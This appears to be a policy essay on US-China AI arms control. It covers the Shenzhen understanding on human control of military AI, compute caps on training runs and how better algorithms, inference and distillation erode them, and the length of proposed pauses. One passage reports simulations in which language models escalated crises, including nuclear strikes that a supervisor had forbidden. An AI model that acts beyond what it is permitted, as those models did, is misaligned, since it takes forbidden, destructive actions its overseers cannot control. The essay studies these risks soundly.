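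New START's notification system worked because the treaty listed the events that each side had to report. The AI channel has no published list, so either government could stay silent about an embarrassing accident without breaking a promise. Triolo adds that the channel will last only if the two sides can protect the sensitive information passing through it. In a November speech reported by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up.

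A notification channel is meant to stop a mistake from becoming a crisis. It does not limit any capability, so it would be unfair to judge it as an arms limit. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. A phone call might prevent that if the recipient believes it, but a government that had launched a real attack would also have good reason to call it an accident.

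### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two different descriptions he gave of the agreement. In one, humans must take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

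These versions differ greatly in scope. Choosing which truck to hit is a military decision but hardly a major operation, so a promise that covers only major operations may not apply to a drone that finds and attacks a single vehicle on its own.

No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times (2026), relaying Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report mentions no military rule and presents these as things Xi called for, whereas Bessent presents an agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't mention limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz.

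| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both presidents agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | No major military operation without a human | AI should always remain under human control |

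Beijing may accept Bessent's version and prefer not to publicise it. But if the two governments disagreed about what they had promised in Shenzhen, they would have no text to consult. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the rule would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### What a human can approve in 29 seconds

Even a written rule requiring a human to take part would allow AI to find and rank targets and recommend when to strike. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm every attack or could approve a whole operation at once. If one approval could cover a whole operation, the rule would restrict nothing.

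Suppose an AI system picks 1,000 targets for a one-day operation and sorts them into ten lists of 100. One officer has eight hours to review them.

| What the officer approves | Number of decisions | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| The operation | 1 | 8 hours |
| Each list | 10 | 48 minutes |
| Each target | 1,000 | 29 seconds |

All three arrangements involve a human. Suppose also that the system is wrong about 10% of the targets, and that an officer with 29 seconds for each catches a fifth of the mistakes. Eighty wrong strikes would go ahead with human approval. If a rule required five minutes per target, the same day's work would take eleven officers, or the operation would have to slow down.

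Armies want AI partly because it is fast, so a rule that slowed them down would be much harder to agree on. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He fears that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations.

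Experiments give some reason to worry about the recommendations. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated international crises. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden. These were simulations, companies have since replaced the models, and no army had trained them for the job, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real military system would err. But a general who followed bad advice from such a model would still comply with the Shenzhen understanding.

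Verification would be difficult whatever the wording. Fujimoto and Benz point out that treaty verification has relied on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25. No instrument can measure whether an officer thought about a target or just clicked on it. A government could show its rival the records of each approval, but it could also edit them, and the records would reveal how its targeting works. Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in their "dead zone" for similar reasons.

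Another approach would be to define the degrees of autonomy first. Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that states ban autonomous weapons that work independently of humans and agree on a scale of how much each weapon does by itself. They also want states to disclose more about the autonomous weapons they have or plan. An agreed scale would at least let the two governments say which of the table's rows they meant.

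### Proposals to limit development itself

The most detailed proposal for a limit on AI development is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

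Verification would rest on specialised AI chips, which governments can count. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a thousand would reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and ten would reach 10²² in the same time. Inspectors could probably find a thousand chips, but ten would fit in a single rack. Even at the largest sites, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them, because a data centre with 100,000 chips could reach the banned level in about seven hours.

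A treaty that tracked only the chips on each party's own territory would miss computing power rented abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. The earlier rules had let Chinese customers rent computing power in data centres abroad. For a treaty to cover such use, countries that host large data centres would have to join it or accept inspectors.

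The research ban is harder to check than the limit on training, because a researcher can work on a new algorithm with a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues propose legal prohibitions backed by several kinds of verification. The research ban makes their draft much broader than a cap on training, and broader than most nuclear agreements, which generally did not restrict weapons research. They concede that advances in AI could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

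Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set out a looser plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). According to the news agency ANI, it has three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company could see things that satellites and chip counts would miss. But their presence alone doesn't limit AI development, and a company that admits them voluntarily can presumably end the arrangement.

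Fujimoto and Benz count a third idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as arms control, although it requires no signed agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues named it in 2025 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What it restricts | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|
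| MIRI draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; some research | Tracking chips and checking their use; other methods for research |
| Amodei's essay | Companies first, governments later | The pace of the most advanced AI development | Outside evaluators inside companies |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | States able to sabotage a rival | Bids for sole dominance in AI | Each state's own intelligence |

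One weakness of sabotage as a substitute for a treaty is that nobody has agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance, so a government could attack a project that its owner considered ordinary. The MIRI draft addresses this by setting a numerical limit. The limit is crude, but both sides would know when one of them had exceeded it.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, give three reasons for using nuclear arms control as the model for AI. They consider the dangers comparable in scale, nuclear treaties provide the longest record of hostile superpowers building ways to check on each other, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. Familiarity makes the comparison easier to explain but isn't evidence that it's right. The verification record is the strongest reason, though their paper also argues that arms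 control isn't ready for AI.

It also sets out three differences, taken from a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments developed nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, while AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. And AI changes so quickly that negotiators may find they have limited last year's technology.

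In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) also warn that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. They add that decisions about releasing a model can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction.

The role of private companies is a difficulty, but treaties have dealt with it before. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit privately owned chemical plants, because governments that joined had to make their companies cooperate. Fujimoto and Benz mention chemical weapons treaties as a useful comparison but set them aside for lack of space. These treaties are a better guide to handling private companies than New START, whose inspectors visited military bases.

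AI software is easy to copy and hide, but training the largest models takes many advanced chips. The US government bases its export controls on the assumption that it can restrict access to these chips. Bessent said in November that the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy with a licence. He also said that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own supply. Chips are easiest to track while only a few suppliers make them, but American restrictions give China a reason to become another supplier.

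Rapid technological change was also a problem for nuclear negotiators. Missiles with multiple warheads, for example, arrived during the SALT I talks. The problem with AI differs only in degree, but the difference may be large enough to matter.

Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that one could retell the history of the nuclear arms race with AI in place of the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers in 1972, 27 years after the first nuclear test, when neither could expect to regain a decisive lead. The Soviets signed the 1963 test ban only after they had caught up in atmospheric testing. The AI race is at an earlier stage. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the comparison holds, it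 supports limits on AI in principle but implies that the two countries won't agree to them soon.

### The case for starting small

The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought its working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. McGuire thinks these limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He still sees value in dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces risk through openness and cooperation without limiting any weapon. Fujimoto and Benz also concede that it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to a 2020 proposal by Horowitz and colleagues for the leading AI countries to be more open about military AI.

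The two governments' public positions support McGuire's judgement. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, his Commerce Department tightened the chip rules, which China publicly opposed. Bessent said that the rule on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition" and called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The understanding does not restrict AI development because the United States wants to stay ahead in it, much as it wanted to keep its lead in multiple warheads in 1969.

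Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes starting with a short list of risks that both sides can treat as technical problems. The list includes models that help with cyberattacks, models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to produce, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two governments would compare how they test for these risks. Bessent said in November that he expected such an exchange, including on testing advanced models before release.

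Testing methods are easier to share than the models themselves, but sharing them still carries risks. A good test for whether a model can design a pathogen partly describes how to design one, and the results would show a rival how capable the model is. The two countries could begin with tests for ordinary faults such as defective code, although success there would reveal little about whether they could cooperate on weapons.

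Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University regards a conversation about risk as the most realistic short-term goal. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. An incident channel gives neither side anything it would otherwise have made concessions to get, so the usual objection to narrow deals, that they give away bargaining power, is weak here. Neither side has to turn down a broader agreement either, because nobody has offered one.

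A more serious risk is that the public mistakes a promise of human control for a limit on AI, and pressure for real limits fades, as it did after the 1963 test ban. There is little sign of that so far. After the Shenzhen meeting, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and said it couldn't wait until 2027.

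## What a cap on AI training would leave free

A compute cap, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, forbids training runs above a stated size. Without the draft's research ban, such a cap would resemble the SALT I limit on missile launchers, because it would restrict the largest and most visible equipment but leave developers free to make better use of the compute they were still allowed.

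### Why large training runs are easy to limit

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading AI model, but only a few to run it. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training can therefore focus on a few very large sites, which are hard to miss. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the power use of one H100, a common AI chip, to that of an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much electricity as a town.

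New chips are even easier to count. Scher guesses that about three factories make the processors for all of them, so inspectors could record everything that leaves those factories. He is less confident about small clusters that companies already own. MIRI's draft sets the threshold at the equivalent of eight H100s, which cost $200,000 to $300,000 in total.

A cap would also interrupt little ordinary business, because people could keep using existing models. Governments already write training compute into their rules. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites the EU AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order that used 10²⁶. Those thresholds determine which models need closer regulation, but they don't forbid anything.

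### Better algorithms and data

A developer at the cap can still raise its algorithmic efficiency, which means using less compute to reach a given level of performance. Researchers do this by improving a model's design, training procedure or training data, and the cap leaves developers free to use all such improvements. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models that used about the same training compute, GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Epoch AI calculates from OpenAI's models that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

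Much of the progress still possible under a cap may come from data. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use other models to write some of it. If a cap kept them from spending money on larger training runs, they could spend it on data instead. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability, which can be used to estimate how much a cap would slow AI. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale. The paper estimates that better algorithms and data would still add about 0.3 points a year if training compute were held fixed. The 1.05-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would take about 1.9 years to cover at the usual pace and 3.5 years at fixed compute.

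On these figures, a cap would roughly halve the pace if researchers kept finding improvements at the same rate. The gain at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the 3.5 years could be anywhere from two to ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports a similar proportion. It estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, so efficiency accounts for 30% to 53% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

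### More inference compute

Many models give better answers if they compute for longer, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning. Ord suggests a rough rule that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth a fivefold increase in training compute. By this rule, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute it wants would need about 27 times as much inference compute to make up the difference, and one limited to a hundredth would need more than 700 times as much. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute.

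The rule overstates the value of inference in some cases. Extra inference helps most with problems that reward methodical work and have answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many techniques also reach a plateau, after which more computation adds nothing until researchers improve the model. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adds that, in a common model of the trade-off, extra inference brings diminishing returns, as extra training does.

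Inference also needs chips, so a data centre that can run a million copies of a model can run only about 37,000 if each copy uses 27 times as much compute. Extra inference is therefore a good substitute for a larger training run on a few important tasks, but a poor one for a service with millions of users. This limit would not reassure a government worried about weapons research, where a few tasks may be enough.

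The extra cost may not last either. In April 2025, o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens (word fragments) to solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the overall cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 27-fold increase in cost would disappear in one and a half to two years. But some of the fall comes from small models that learned from the latest large ones, and a cap would reduce the supply of new large models.

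### Further training of existing models

After the main training run (pre-training), developers usually train a model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads OpenAI's published charts as showing that ten times as much reinforcement learning gives the same gain as three times as much inference. By his ratios for inference, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is therefore worth slightly more than doubling the original training run.

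Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute while it was a tiny part of the total. If it rises from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, total training compute grows by only about 9%. By July 2025, however, a chart from xAI suggested that the company had used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model. Another tenfold increase from that level would multiply total training compute by 5.5, so a developer under a cap would soon reach the limit.

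Epoch AI thinks Ord may underrate reinforcement learning. His estimate uses a few points on charts whose scales OpenAI had mostly removed. In one set of smaller experiments, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in compute.

Whether a cap left developers free to keep training existing models would depend on how the agreement counted compute. Suppose a model that predates the agreement took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the cap applied to the total compute behind a model, nobody could legally train it further. If the cap applied to each run separately, a developer could legally keep adding runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten of them would double the total. Negotiators could prevent this with one sentence applying the cap to total compute, so it is one of the few substitutes that a cap could prohibit.

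### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, which takes much less compute than training it on raw text. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small copy of the early language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's capability and took 3% as much compute to train. If the same ratio held for today's models, which is a big assumption, a small model trained at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could come close to a larger one trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

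Distillation saves less compute than it appears to, because developers usually count only the compute used to train the student model, not the teacher. It can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, but Epoch AI notes that if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation doesn't give access to anything better than that run produced. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and seem to do better on standard tests than in other uses.

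A cap would therefore affect old and new capabilities very differently. Developers could go on using models that existed before the agreement to train smaller ones for years. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) states that this process, distillation, "decouples deployment capabilities from the original training run".

### Small specialised models

A developer that cares about only one task can spend all its permitted compute on it. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play only the board game Go. Two copies of the model played 25,000 games against each other, each searching through possible moves as it played. The developers then trained the model to predict the moves it would choose after such a search, and repeated the process. The resulting system played Go extremely well.

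Large models show some specialisation too. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's models did better on a programming test, and worse on a test that uses images, than their general capability would predict. They call this weak evidence that companies prioritise different skills.

How far a small model can catch up with a large one depends partly on how performance is measured. Scores on most tests stop at 100%, so a small model eventually matches a large one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) contrasts such scores with measures that have no ceiling, like skill at games or the length of task a model can complete. On measures without a ceiling, a developer with far more compute can stay ahead indefinitely. A specialised model is therefore a close substitute for a large one when a task only needs to be done well enough, as in reading a scan, but a worse substitute when the aim is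 to beat a rival.

Barnett's plan would permit small training runs and runs for narrow, safe purposes. Someone would have to decide which narrow purposes are safe, and they couldn't tell that from the number of operations in a run.

### Developers in states outside the agreement

A cap binds only the states that join. China was free to build the missiles that the INF Treaty banned for the United States and Russia, and a state outside an AI agreement would be free to train large models. Companies and researchers could also move there. Barnett thinks members could manage a few such states through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force, but that the agreement would become unworkable if too many chips were outside it.

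Chip supply is the main restraint on states outside the agreement. In Barnett's plan, new chips go only to monitored data centres, so a state that stayed out would have to rely on the chips it had or make its own. Its progress would then depend mostly on how quickly better algorithms let it do more with those chips. The same improvements weaken a cap inside the agreement, because they let developers train more capable models without using more computing power.

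### How quickly a cap erodes

Let g be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, so that a capability needing a certain amount of training compute now needs 1/g as much a year from now. If a capability needs R times the cap today, it will need R/gᵗ times the cap after t years. It falls below the cap after

t = ln R / ln g.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and others, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of g, about 3 for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate is about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 by one method and about 60 by another.

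| Estimate of g | Needs 10 times the cap now | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ho and others, 2024) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 (MIRI, lower figure) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 (MIRI, higher figure) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

For a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what Ord says developers used to pre-train the leading models of 2025, the first column shows when a run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would be enough. The last column shows when 10²² would be enough, which ten chips can do in a month. By then, counting large data centres would no longer help. Barnett describes both stages and notes that parties can respond to the first by lowering the cap. To keep pace with a g of 6, they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²² within two years.

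Better hardware lets more developers afford a training run of a given size, though it doesn't weaken a cap stated in operations. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If the computing needed for a given capability also falls threefold each year (g = 3), the cost of that capability falls almost fourfold a year.

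Developers can also combine these substitutes. With a g of 3, a developer facing a tenfold gap would narrow it to about 3.3-fold in a year, and by Ord's rule could cover the rest immediately with 5.6 times as much inference. This is probably too optimistic, because improvements overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined several improvements that should together have made training 21.7 times as efficient, but it became only 7.9 times as efficient.

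### Why the estimates of g disagree

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training through 2023 and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. It assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any time, which Epoch AI calls clearly false. Other estimates of g are still close to the 2024 figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between 3 and 4, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei.

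Ho and colleagues used a different method in 2025. They measured how capability rises with compute in three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in one way at several sizes. They then attributed any later progress that compute didn't explain to algorithms and data. Two of the families gave a g of 4 and 5. The third gave 20, and they can't explain why. Their full range is 1 to 50. They excluded distilled models because the count would leave out the teacher model's compute.

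MIRI included distilled models and used a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on a general index, it measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to train any model with that score fell between 2023 and 2025. Depending on the score, that amount fell by a factor of about 2 to about 30,000 per year. The median factor is 16, and a weighted average is 57, which MIRI rounds to 60. The median is the safer figure because the one extreme result pulls up the average.

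In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the result depended on models like Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms. Without Grok 3 and one similar model, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that this answered much of the objection. But many of the later models also use more inference, so the method counts some of the improvement from inference as a gain in training efficiency.

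Most overall estimates of how fast the compute needed to train a given capability falls span a wide range. MIRI expects it to fall by a factor of about 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with a range of 2 to 50. On Epoch AI's range, a capability that now needs ten times the cap would become trainable under the cap in anywhere from seven months to more than three years. Even the longest of these periods is shorter than the five-year term of SALT I.

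### Catching up and moving ahead

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some model has reached it. The other kind is frontier progress, where better algorithms lead to capabilities that no model has had before.

Developers catching up to the frontier may progress faster than those advancing it, because they can train on data produced by the first model to reach a capability and they already know the capability is achievable. Sometimes they also know details of the method. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws a similar distinction, counting only new tasks as capability gains and better work on an old task as an efficiency gain.

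A cap would therefore be better at delaying capabilities beyond those of any existing model than at stopping the spread of existing ones, to which MIRI's high figures apply. If nobody trained larger models, there would also be less and less to catch up with, and the higher estimates of g would probably stop being true after a few years.

### Why progress might slow under a cap

Gundlach and colleagues give the strongest reason to think that recent values of g would not hold under a cap. Language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, by an earlier estimate. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. Most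 of the 22,000-fold gain is therefore unexplained at small scale.

They attribute most of it to a few changes that help more as training runs grow. The main one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In their experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the pattern continues up to 10²³ FLOP, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

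So researchers may have found fewer improvements than it seems, while larger budgets made the existing ones more valuable. A gain of less than a hundredfold in eleven years is at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs ten times the cap would stay out of reach for at least five and a half years.

That is too favourable to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far larger than any run in these experiments. A developer at the cap would already have most of the transformer's advantage and would lose only its further growth. The experiments also stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about 10²³ depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI calculates from the same results that efficiency at 10²³ rose 2.2-fold a year, which would close a tenfold gap in just under three years. It also notes that capabilities improved in the previous year without much growth in training compute, and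 thinks better data explains this more easily than larger runs do.

Researchers need large experiments as well as large final runs. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A cap would prevent anyone from testing which ideas work above it, and researchers might shelve some until it ended.

Developers would adapt, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that current algorithms work best in large training runs partly because companies have been paying for large runs. Under a lasting limit, companies might look for algorithms that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) forecasts that research will be less productive when compute is fixed, but lists ways round this,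 including experiments that use less compute and better predictions from small experiments.

Under a cap, g would probably be lower than it has been recently, so the times in the table are more likely to be too short than too long. But a fixed cap would last a decade only if the actual times were several times longer than those in the table.

### Widening the limit

The parties could limit chips, research or the capabilities of the models that people use, as well as training runs. Each added limit would close some gaps and require inspectors to see more.

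| What the agreement limits | Main substitutes still free | What inspectors would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | All of the above | Large data centres, and enough of their work to tell training from inference |
| Number and use of chips | Better algorithms and data; chips in states outside | All but the smallest clusters, the output of chip factories, and the kind of work each cluster does |
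| Research | More inference; wider use of known methods | Researchers' unpublished work, including secret government projects |
| Deployed capability | Stronger models that developers keep for their own use | The models themselves, or what people ask them to do |

Limits on chips fit best with the inspections that states have accepted before, because chips are physical objects and each is in one place. Scher describes two ways to check what the chips are doing. One is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A large training run needs constant traffic between groups, whereas inference needs very little, so inspectors could check the cables and learn almost nothing about the work. Better methods of training over slow connections would make this check less effective. The other is for the owner to give inspectors details of some of its work, which they repeat on other chips to see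 whether the results match. This would tell inspectors more, but they would see code and data that a company or an army may badly want to protect.

A limit on research would deal with the main cause of erosion, and Barnett thinks some such limit is necessary if governments want to restrain AI for more than a few months. A research limit is also the hardest kind to verify. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, which is feasible while few people can advance the field. But governments would have to prove that they had no secret AI programme, and any that had one would be unlikely to let inspectors in. Interviews will also achieve much less if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

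Governments could instead ask for a measure of the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report how much less compute they need each year to reach a given test score. This would give the parties a current value of g, so they would know how fast their cap was eroding. Companies would reveal the pace of their research without revealing their ideas. However, an accurate figure might require a company to train extra models it has no other use for, and a rival would have to trust the company's own numbers.

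Rules on deployed capability most directly address what governments fear, since they apply to what a model can do however its developer built it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports growing agreement among researchers that training thresholds are useful as a first screen but need rules on inference alongside them. Ord sees a difficulty with inference rules, which have to cover how each person uses a model, whereas a training threshold sorts models into those that could be dangerous and those that couldn't. He suggests a compromise that would apply to very large models and to smaller ones given extra training to benefit from long inference.

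Software is harder to inspect than chips because it is so easy to copy. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove it had deleted every copy of one. Inspectors could read users' requests to look for forbidden uses, or they could check that chips run only approved models, which would reveal less. Companies would probably resist both. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed commercial secrets.

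Barnett argues for limiting training mainly because controlling a dangerous model once it exists would be harder. A few chips can run such a model, so inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters anywhere in the world. A three-year cap would at least postpone the need for that monitoring.

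## End dates and revision in limits on AI

Proposed limits on AI development range from a six-week delay to a treaty with no end date. Their supporters disagree about how long researchers would need to make stronger models safe. Some would end a limit when that work succeeds rather than on a fixed date.

### How much time, and for what

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dario Amodei didn't sign it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He finds current models far more informative. He thinks the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave companies "an extra year or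 two" before models became critically capable, and they used that time for alignment (making models behave as people intend). He wants slower progress but not a pause, which his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. During the slowdown, developers would build no dangerous systems until they know "with high confidence" how to build them safely, and nobody knows when that would be.

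Other proposals do have dates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matched the top human experts, and restart in 2040. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's proposal, by contrast has unlimited duration.

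| Proposal | Length | What it restrains | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | Learning to control AI, or preparing for it |
| Amodei | A year or two | The pace of progress | Alignment and testing |
| Plan A | Five years | Frontier development in the United States and China | Avoiding a race to superintelligence |
| Hardwired pause | About ten years | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Using existing models without the disruption of new ones |
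| MIRI draft | Unlimited | Large training runs, chips and some research | Preventing superintelligence |

### How overhang builds up

An overhang is a stock of unused improvements that builds up during a restriction and that developers can use at once when the restriction ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) explains the overhang argument against a six-month pause. While nobody trains large models, chips keep getting faster and cheaper, and researchers keep finding better algorithms, perhaps a little more slowly. When the pause ends, every company rushes to use both. AI then improves in one jump instead of gradually, and developers lose the chance to find faults in slightly stronger models before they build much stronger ones.

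If the compute available for training grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, close to the best-known estimate, the product of the two is the yearly growth in effective compute, or how much better equipped a developer is for the next training run. As a rough upper bound, effective compute after a two-year ban on large training runs alone would be 2.5² × 3², or about 56, times what it was at the start.

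| What the agreement limits for two years | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Effective compute at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 6.25 | 9 | 56 times |
| Training runs and the stock of chips | 1 | 9 | 9 times |
| Training runs and research | 6.25 | 1 | 6 times |
| All three | 1 | 1 | No change |

The last two rows assume that a research ban works perfectly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors who review training on monitored chips can't rule out work on algorithms in secret data centres. If such work went on, the violator would benefit from it when the pause ended.

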